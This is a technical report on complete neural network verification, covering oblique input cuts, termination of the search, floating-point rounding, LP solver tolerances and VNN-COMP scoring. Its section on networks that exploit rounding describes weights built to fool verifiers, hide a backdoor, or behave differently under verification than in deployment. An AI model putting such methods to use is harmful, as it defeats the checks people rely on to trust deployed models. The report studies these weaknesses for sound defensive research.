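For M, the new coordinates are s = y − x and t = x + y. (Hjort and Rezine divide both by √2 to preserve lengths.) On the active side, s lies between 0 and 1 and t between 0 and 2. The neuron is now stable and M = (s + t)/2, but the upper limit on M is still 1.5, as it was before the cut. The ranges of s and t form a tilted rectangle of area 1, twice that of the triangle it encloses, and the limit comes from the corner s = 1, t = 2, which is the input (1/2, 3/2), outside the square (own arithmetic).

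DCut therefore runs bound propagation a second time in the old coordinates, with the neuron still fixed as active. This gives M = x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. On the inactive side M = x, which is also at most 1, so one cut proves the claim.

For A ≥ 0, the pass in the new coordinates succeeds instead. On the side where x ≥ y, the old coordinates give only x − y ≥ −1, while in the new ones A equals the coordinate x − y, whose range starts at 0 (own arithmetic). A tool with only one of the passes would leave one of the two examples undecided.

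DCut also has to keep the bounds from earlier passes. In Hjort and Rezine's version of M, x goes through a ReLU too. Inside the tilted rectangle x can be as low as −1/2, so DCut would treat this second neuron as unstable if it had not kept the earlier bound x ≥ 0 (own arithmetic).

### The band between the phases

In deeper layers, the lower and upper formulas for a neuron's input usually differ, because earlier unstable neurons have introduced an error. A single cut can't follow the true switching surface, which may also have corners. DCut then makes up to three subproblems. Where the lower formula is at least 0, the neuron is active, and where the upper formula is at most 0, it is inactive. The third subproblem is the band in between, where the lower formula is at most 0, the upper one is at least 0, and the neuron stays unstable.

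In the first layer, the two formulas are the same, so the band is just the switching surface. For M, this is the line y = x, which both triangles already contain. The procedure as printed would still create a third subproblem for the line, since the line contains inputs, but that subproblem closes immediately because y − x is 0 everywhere on the line (own derivation).

Hjort and Rezine prove that DCut is sound but write that termination "is not guaranteed in general", because it depends on the quality of the bounds and on the choice of neuron. For example, suppose that a later neuron computes ReLU(A − 1/4) and the claim is that its output is at most 1/2. The claim is false, since the output is 3/4 at (1, 0). With the lines that DCut uses, the lower and upper formulas for A − 1/4 are the constants −1/4 and 3/4. These bounds don't prove the neuron active or inactive at any input, so the band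 is the entire square. The middle of the square, where the output is 0, is not a counterexample. If DCut picks this neuron, the new subproblem is identical to the old one, including its bounds, weights and scores. DCut therefore picks the neuron again, and the search never ends (own derivation).

If DCut cuts along x = y first, A − 1/4 becomes x − y − 1/4 on one side and y − x − 1/4 on the other. Both expressions are exact, so the next cut leaves no band. An LP on the piece where x − y ≥ 1/4 then returns (1, 0).

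A verifier can also avoid the band by fixing the neuron's phase in the network and using the cut only to shrink the region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) does this in a version of α,β-CROWN. The active subproblem keeps every input at which the upper formula is at least 0, and the inactive one keeps every input at which the lower formula is at most 0. The band belongs to both, but the neuron's phase is fixed in each. In the example, both subproblems keep the whole square, but the neuron outputs A − 1/4 in one and 0 in the other. As in any ReLU splitting, the tree is finite whatever the search order.

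### An order that must end

If a verifier can settle a neuron only by cutting the input space, the order of the cuts matters. The search is guaranteed to end if it always cuts along the switching surface of a neuron in the first layer that still has unstable neurons (own derivation).

1. First-layer neurons receive linear functions of the network's inputs. A cut along z = 0 therefore leaves exactly one phase on each side, and the search records it.
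2. Once a path has settled the whole first layer, the second-layer neurons also receive linear functions of the inputs on the remaining region. Cuts settle them in the same way, and so on through the layers.
3. If N neurons were unstable at the start, a path has none left after at most N cuts.
4. On the remaining region f is linear, and an LP over the input box and the recorded cuts finds its minimum.

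The search that Bhowmick and colleagues use for Lipschitz constants follows the same order. For verification, the order could be looser, because it is enough that every neuron feeding into the chosen one is stable. A search could also enter the band up to a fixed number of times in a row before it has to return to the first unsettled layer, similar to the caps on bisections in a mixed search.

*Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents LayerSAR, a verifier that splits neurons in this order. It finds the first layer that still has unstable neurons and cuts along the one with the widest input range. It stores the region as a list of linear constraints and runs bound propagation on a box around it, using LPs to tighten the box after each cut. The paper's completeness theorem states that if the property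 is true, the search ends with a proof within depth d, where d is the number of neurons left unstable by the first pass.

The last step of their proof depends on how the verifier tests the property on a region with no unstable neurons. LayerSAR uses a solver to look for an input that satisfies the constraints and strictly violates the property. An LP solver treats the strict inequality as non-strict, so on the active piece of A ≥ 0 it returns a point on the diagonal, where A is 0. The verifier can then return neither true nor false, and it has no neuron left to cut. Minimising f and comparing the minimum with 0 fixes this, as it does for Gokavarapu's exactness gate (own derivation).

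Ordinary bound propagation can fail to prove a true claim even when no neuron is unstable and it uses both the original and the tilted coordinates. Hjort and Rezine suggest that it can analyse the network once no neuron is unstable. An example where it fails is the claim f ≥ 0 for f = 3·ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(2y − x − 1/2) on the unit square. Both neurons are active on the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1), where f = 2x − y − 1/2 and the minimum is 0. The rectangle around this triangle that is aligned with the second neuron's switching surface also has a corner at (0.4, 0.7), where 2x − y − 1/2 = −0.4. Bound propagation in the original coordinates gives an even lower value, so the claim stays unproved unless an LP takes the triangle's constraints into account (own arithmetic).

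Zhou and colleagues' faster substitute for an LP doesn't close this triangle either. With a single constraint, their method is exact, because the best multiplier lies at one of finitely many breakpoints and the method finds it by sorting them. On the active piece of A, it finds the multiplier 1 directly, where gradient ascent might only approach it. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On the triangle above, with the whole square as the box, it sets the first multiplier to 1, finds that the second should stay at 0, and remains at a bound of −0.5. Reaching the true minimum of 0 requires multipliers of 3 and 1 together (own arithmetic).

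*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends Bhowmick's search, in the same order, to any continuous piecewise linear unit, including max-pooling. Each subproblem covers a polyhedron of inputs, and the algorithm records the first layer with undecided neurons. Splittgerber states that the algorithm is guaranteed to terminate, which follows from the finite number of linear pieces. In such a network, M can be a single max-pooling unit whose two pieces meet along the same line y = x.

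On 180 ACAS Xu problems without a time limit, Yin and colleagues compared their order with three other rules for choosing the neuron. The other rules could cut each neuron at most once.

| Rule for choosing the neuron | Problems left open | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| First unsettled layer | 0 | 188 |
| Random | 17 | 73,241 |
| Gradient score | 21 | 7,066 |
| Dependencies within a layer | 20 | 4,978 |

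All the open problems belong to one property. They show what happens when a neuron in a later layer can be cut only once and that cut leaves it unstable. The paper's example has one input x between −1 and 1, a neuron s₁ = ReLU(x) and a second neuron with input 4·s₁ − 1. After two cuts, the first through the second neuron, x lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron is still unstable there because it switches at x = 1/4. The results are not evidence against rules that fix a neuron's phase in the network, since one such split stabilizes a neuron in any layer.

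### What fewer subproblems cost

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks and properties from ReluVal's evaluation. Each instance pairs one network with one property. They measured the number of subproblems each tool analysed, the depths at which subproblems closed, and the run time on a 16-core machine.

DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of the instances, including all 39 instances of property 3 and 38 of the 44 instances of property 1. On one instance of property 1, DCut verified 17,532 subproblems and ReluVal verified 621,592, about 35 times as many. On one instance of property 3, the counts were 64 and 33,000, over 500 times as many. Both ratios were calculated for this report.

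These counts do not measure the effect of the cuts alone, because DCut also reuses bounds from earlier passes and bounds unstable neurons with Neurify's linear bounds, which are tighter than ReluVal's constant upper bound. A fairer test of oblique cuts would give the bisecting tool the same linear bounds and let it reuse bounds from earlier passes.

Hjort and Rezine conclude that DCut has a lower average depth, but its average was lower than ReluVal's in only 45.82% of instances, and in only 22.72% for property 1. They suggest that DCut closes easy regions early, so the hard ones dominate the average, or that its rule for choosing neurons makes poor progress. The depths are also hard to compare, because DCut can split a subproblem three ways and ReluVal only two.

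DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the instances. In at least 82% it therefore analysed fewer subproblems without saving any time (own arithmetic). Hjort and Rezine attribute this to the LPs. With five inputs, each piece needs one LP to check that it isn't empty and ten to find the range of every coordinate. A split into three pieces can therefore need 33 LPs, and each piece then takes two passes of bound propagation (own arithmetic). Most instances were also easy, which left little time to save. DCut finished 90.62% of all instances within 10 seconds, taking 0.69 seconds on average for those.

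Solving more LPs can still reduce the total running time. Yin and colleagues ran LayerSAR with LPs tightening the range of every input after each cut, and again with LPs for the first input only. The first version took 1.16 million iterations and 188 seconds, and the second took 1.48 billion iterations and 436,330 seconds. Using fewer LPs made LayerSAR's search over a thousand times larger, whereas DCut was compared with a fast tool that bisects well on five inputs.

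Zhou and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose LP solver, with their own routine on a graphics card. Even when stopped after ten steps, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while their routine took 0.0028 seconds with similar accuracy. They then tested two ways of using linear constraints while bisecting the input. Box clipping, which takes less computation, only shrinks the box to fit the constraints. Neuron clipping also uses them to tighten the bounds of individual neurons. The table compares neuron clipping with the better of their two box-clipping variants on three competition benchmarks. Both verified the same number of properties on each benchmark.

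| Benchmark | Box clipping: subproblems | Seconds | Neuron clipping: subproblems | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 2,557,715 | 150.25 | 1,533,068 | 168.57 |
| lsnc | 66,412,652 | 98.42 | 5,334,421 | 84.30 |
| nn4sys | 2,300,894 | 1,166.08 | 2,141,288 | 2,846.06 |

Neuron clipping always reduces the number of subproblems, but it saves time only on lsnc, where it removes more than 90% of them. On nn4sys it removes 7% and takes more than twice as long. The number of subproblems therefore doesn't reliably predict running time unless the work per subproblem stays the same.

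Clipping of this kind doesn't make bisection terminate either. In input bisection, it uses the linear bound on f to discard the part of the box where that bound already proves the property. On the corner square of width w, the linear upper bound proves M ≤ 1 wherever x + y ≤ 2 − w, which leaves a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1 − w, 1) and (1, 1 − w). The smallest box around this triangle is the whole corner square, and y − x still ranges from −w to w, so clipping tightens neither the box nor the bounds on y − x (own arithmetic). To prove the property on the square, the verifier has to cut along y = x.

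Oblique cuts take more computation as the number of inputs grows. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs, tightening every input range takes 1,568 LPs, two per input. Yin and colleagues report that LayerSAR performed worse than nnenum and Venus2, the successor to Venus, at medium-sized perturbations, which they attribute to its looser bounds. At larger perturbations, where more of the properties are false, LayerSAR found counterexamples more efficiently than either.

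## Rounding, solver tolerances and competition rules

The termination proofs for both kinds of search assume exact real numbers. Verifiers normally compute in floating point, which rounds each number to a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision, 53 in double). Rounding makes bisection end in cases where it would run forever in exact arithmetic. ReLU splitting still ends, but rounding may make its answer wrong. Both effects matter most when the margin is close to zero.

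### Bisection runs out of numbers

Single precision has 1,065,353,217 values from 0 to 1. After enough halvings, the endpoints of an interval are neighbouring values, with no value between them to split at. This takes 24 halvings next to 1 and 149 next to 0, where the values are much denser. Every path in the tree is therefore finite, even when the property is tight (own arithmetic).

A verifier that bisects the input has to check for boxes whose lower and upper bounds are neighbouring floating-point numbers in every dimension. The midpoint of two such numbers rounds to one of them, so one half is identical to the parent, and a verifier without the check splits the same box forever. With the check, it can finish the box by running the network on the corners, because the machine can't represent any input in between. The proof then covers every input the machine can represent, but not every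 real input.

For M ≤ 1 the search is quick because the only open box at each level is the corner square. It ends after 24 levels of four-way splits and four runs of the network. With ordinary rounding it ends one level earlier, because at width 2^−23 the upper bound on M is 1 + 2^−24, which rounds to 1, and the verifier wrongly accepts this as a proof (own arithmetic).

For A ≥ 0 with a lower line of slope 0 or 1, the search has to split along the whole diagonal until it reaches neighbouring values. It ends with about 3.2 billion leaves, which a graphics card might manage. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, however, have about 1.4 × 10^45 combinations of values, which would take 4 × 10^28 years at a billion per second (own arithmetic), so bisection is guaranteed to end there only in principle.

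### Storing the network changes it

Bisection never terminates on the claim |x − 1/3| > 0 because no midpoint equals 1/3. But a file can't store 1/3 exactly. The nearest single-precision value is 11,184,811/2^25, an odd multiple of 2^−25. After k halvings of the interval from 0 to 1, each midpoint is an odd multiple of 2^−(k+1). Bisection therefore samples the stored constant after 24 halvings, finds that f is exactly 0 there, and reports a counterexample. One more halving makes the constant an endpoint of both halves, so the neuron is stable in each and bisection also proves the non-strict claim |x − 1/3| ≥ 0. In double precision, bisection samples the constant after 53 halvings (own arithmetic).

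This depends on how the network is written. The function |3x − 1| bends at the same place, and a file stores its weights 3 and −1 exactly. In exact arithmetic, no floating-point input makes 3x − 1 zero. But at x = 11,184,811/2^25, the product 3x is 1 + 2^−25, which rounds to 1 in single precision, so the network outputs 0. Many processors can multiply and add in one step, rounding only once, and the output at this input is then 2^−25, or about 0.00000003. The strict claim |3x − 1| > 0 can therefore be true for every floating-point input on one machine but false on another (own arithmetic).

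Rounding the weights can also give a tight property, one that holds with zero margin, a small positive or negative margin. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 workshop paper, that floating point cannot represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, and that adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the sum. For example, f = 0.1x + 0.2x − 0.3x is zero for every x between 0 and 1 if the weights are exact. With weights stored in single precision, f is exactly −2^−27·x, so the property f ≥ 0 fails for x > 0. In double precision, f is 2^−55·x and the property holds (own arithmetic). A user has to know which of these versions of f the verifier analysed before trusting its verdict on a tight property.

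### What a solver's tolerance does to a tight leaf

The completeness proof for ReLU splitting ends by solving an LP for the exact minimum of f on each leaf. Most LP solvers work only to a tolerance. Gurobi, which Ladner and colleagues list as a requirement of several competition tools, by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10^−6.

In the active leaf of M ≤ 1, the LP maximises y under the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ 1. The tolerance permits the answer y = 1.000001, which makes f equal to −0.000001. (On a problem this simple, a solver would probably return y = 1 exactly, but in a larger one the extreme input usually depends on several constraints at once.) What happens next depends on the verifier:

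- If it takes the number at face value, it reports a true property as false.
- If it runs the network on the returned input, M really is 1.000001, but the input lies outside the box.
- If it first moves the input back into the box, M is 1 and there is no violation. The leaf has no neuron left to split, so the search has no answer.
- If it accepts any minimum above −0.000001 as proof, it proves M ≤ 1, and it also "proves" the false claim M ≤ 0.9999995.

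The last choice is the proof-side tolerance from the section on stalled searches, except that here the user may not know about it.

A solver can also stop too early. Gurobi accepts a solution as optimal if moving any variable would improve the objective at a rate of at most 10^−6. If f = −0.0000005·x on some leaf and x runs from 0 to 1, the solver may stop at x = 0 and report a minimum of 0, although the true minimum is −0.0000005. With the same slope, if x is a distance in feet that runs up to 60,000 and is not rescaled, the solver can miss a violation of 0.03 (own arithmetic).

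The size of the error also depends on how the verifier sets up the LP. If every neuron has its own variable, an error of 10^−6 in an early layer grows to 0.001 when multiplied by a weight of 1,000. An LP with only the network's inputs as variables avoids this, but the verifier has to multiply the weights together first, and those products contain rounding errors.

Mixed integer programs add another tolerance. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 10^−5 of a whole number. The program limits each unstable neuron's output to u·a, where a is the neuron's 0-1 variable and u is the upper bound on its input. For M at the input (1, 0.5), the neuron is inactive, but with a = 0.00001 it may output 0.00001, and the solver reports M = 1.00001. If the verifier had used loose bounds of −1,000 and 1,000 on the neuron's input, the reported value could be 1.01 (own arithmetic).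 Running the network on (1, 0.5) gives 1, which exposes the error.

An LP solver that works with exact fractions would remove these problems, since every floating-point number is a fraction, but it's much slower. A faster way to keep the proofs sound is to take only the multipliers from the solver and recompute the bound from them with safe rounding. This works because, as in β-CROWN, any non-negative multipliers give a valid lower bound. However, the recomputed bound can be too low to close a tight leaf. If the solver returns β = 0.999999 instead of 1 on the active leaf of A, the recomputed bound is −0.000001, and the verifier can't prove A ≥ 0 (own derivation).

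### Rounding bounds outward

ReluVal, by Wang and colleagues, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. Their example is a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. A machine that keeps seven decimal places rounds both ends to 0, and a later weight of 1,000 then produces 0 instead of a range from 0.00001 to 0.00002. Single precision can store such small numbers, but they are lost when the network adds them to something much larger, because 1 + 0.00000001 rounds to 1.

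Wang and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and found them precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks. Their tests also showed that some counterexamples reported by Reluplex were false, which they attribute to rounding. Reluplex is complete in theory, but its implementation gave wrong answers in these tests.

Outward rounding prevents the verifier from proving some tight properties. If a lower bound should be exactly 0 and any step in computing it rounds, the result is slightly below 0, and f ≥ 0 stays unproved.

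Outward rounding is also hard to do on graphics cards. PyRAT rounds outward on CPUs, but its graphics-card version uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library that gives programs no control over the direction of rounding. In 2025 the PyRAT team told the competition that the tool maintains floating-point soundness. The 2026 description limits this claim to the CPU, and that year the team chose a machine with a graphics card.

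Tsao and Talbot built JET to round outward on graphics cards as well. JET gives every neuron an interval and tightens the intervals forwards from the input and backwards from the negated property. If this doesn't settle a box, JET runs the network on the box's midpoint and then halves the box along its widest input. It marks a box no wider than 10^−6 as undecided, and it returns "unknown" if any such box remains at the end and it has found no counterexample. It would return "unknown" for the strict claim M < 1, because no midpoint lies on the top or right edge of the square (own derivation). JET is therefore sound and always terminates, but it isn't complete.

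They compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark with known answers. Each problem encodes a logical formula as a network, and a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. They gave each tool five minutes per problem and switched off the attacks that the tools usually run first to find counterexamples. The table shows the three smallest problems. "Violated" means that a counterexample exists.

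| Right answer | α,β-CROWN, CPU | α,β-CROWN, GPU | PyRAT, CPU | PyRAT, GPU | Marabou | JET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violated | holds | holds | timeout | holds | violated | violated |
| holds | unknown | unknown | holds | holds | timeout | timeout |
| violated | holds | unknown | timeout | holds | violated | violated |

JET gave no wrong answers but timed out on seven problems. α,β-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each wrongly verified properties that have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark correctly with its competition settings, which use attacks and a mixed integer solver.

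Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong proofs to rounding, but the experiment can't separate rounding from a simpler cause. In SAT ReLU, a counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. The second output is 0 when every input coordinate is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. So f is never negative, and its minimum is exactly 0 whenever the formula has a solution (own derivation). A verifier that accepts a lower bound of 0 as proof of f > 0, as the printed β-CROWN algorithm does, would get these problems wrong even in exact arithmetic.

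Their other test compares Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that returns small boxes guaranteed to contain a true solution. On a system of equations with sines and cosines, three of the six values from Gurobi fell outside the nearest IBEX box. They missed by at most 3.3 × 10^−14 (own arithmetic), far less than Gurobi's default tolerance. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but it gives little evidence of how often a verifier that relies on Gurobi returns a wrong verdict.

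### Networks that exploit rounding

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but someone who chooses the weights can make them large. Single-precision numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 0 for every x between 0 and 1. If the machine subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is x (own arithmetic). A network that contains this sum can therefore behave differently in the verifier and in use if the two do the operations in different orders.

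Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that ordinary trained networks misclassify when run, even though a complete verifier had declared the region around the original image robust. They also constructed networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks whose weights cause rounding to erase the decisive part of a complete verifier's calculation. An attacker could use this to hide a backdoor (behaviour triggered by a particular input pattern) from the verifier.

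Outward rounding doesn't stop every attack of this kind. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounds on a network's exact output from bounds on what the deployed network computes. If x is 1 in the sum above, the exact result is 1, and a verifier that subtracts the large numbers first correctly gets the interval [1, 1]. But a machine that adds them in the other order outputs 0, which is outside the interval (own arithmetic). Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

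To cover the deployed network, the bounds must allow for every order in which the machine might add the terms. In this example they would have to include both 0 and 1. Bounds that wide are useless for a malicious network, but for an ordinary one with moderate weights the extra width is small and matters only if the margin is small too.

### How the yearly competition judges a near miss

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the tool reporting the violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers run the network on the submitted input themselves and ignore the output that the tool reported.

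*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so that it broke the property on the tool's machine but not on the organizers'. The organizers had not seen this in earlier years. The report therefore scores the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss by up to 10^−6. The table shows how many of each tool's answers counted as wrong in the main track.

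| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, tolerance 10^−6 | Accepted proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

For each tool, the increase in wrong answers equals the number of proofs lost (own arithmetic). The tolerance therefore turned accepted proofs into errors, and the tool lost 160 points for each one, 10 for the proof and 150 for the penalty. NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum. Since a tool gives one answer per problem, the tolerance changed the verdict on at least 382 problems. Each tool is credited with the same number of violations under both rules, even though the organisers say the tolerant rule may accept more counterexamples.

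Most of the affected answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and answers "holds" when the samples and a local search find no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. Without the tolerance, SobolBox still had the third-highest number of accepted proofs, 1,122, because the competition checks counterexamples but accepts proofs without checking them unless another tool refutes them. For the four other tools, we can't tell from the counts whether the proof was wrong or the property held by a margin of less than 10^−6.

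The rules changed in 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the older tolerance two contradictory answers could both count as correct. A submitted input must now lie exactly inside the specified region. The organisers run it on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counts in full. If the output is within 10^−4 of breaking it, the tool that submitted it gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.

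The claim "M is at most 1 + m" is true for every m in this table, so a tool is always wrong to submit (1, 0), where M = 1, as a counterexample (own calculations from the published rules).

| m | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10^−6 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | rejected | accepted, and proofs count as wrong | accepted, and proofs still count |
| 0.00005 | rejected | rejected | accepted, and proofs still count |
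| 0.001 | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The 2026 rule protects correct proofs, but two contradictory answers can still both earn full points. This can happen over a wider range than in 2025 because the output tolerance is a hundred times larger. Inputs are checked exactly, which matters for tools that rely on an LP, since a solver with a tolerance of 10^−6 can return an input just outside the box. Such a tool should move the input back into the box before submitting it.

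The competition's files describe the counterexample instead of the property, so strict inequalities become non-strict and vice versa. If the file specifies an input with M ≥ 1, the tool has to prove M < 1, and (1, 0) is an exact counterexample. If it specifies M > 1, the property is M ≤ 1, which is true. Under the 2026 rules, a tool that submits (1, 0) earns full points in both cases, because the output misses the file's constraint by at most 10^−4. Strictness only affects a tool that answers "holds", which loses 150 points for M ≥ 1 but not for M > 1. A tool's points for finding violations therefore don't show that it handles strict inequalities correctly. Agate, a 2026 entrant, couldn't read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

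Specifying a reference program settles borderline cases only for the competition. For the property |3x − 1| > 0, the input 11,184,811/2^25 is an exact counterexample if the reference machine rounds twice, but narrowly fails to be one if it rounds once. The machine that eventually runs the network may round differently. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't define validity independently of the implementation.

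The competition's counts of wrong answers don't measure rounding errors, because they include missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 wrong answers in 2026, and its developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The organisers eventually want to require tools to submit proofs that others can check. A checker using exact fractions could then confirm a proof of a tight property without any tolerance, at least for the network as stored in the file.
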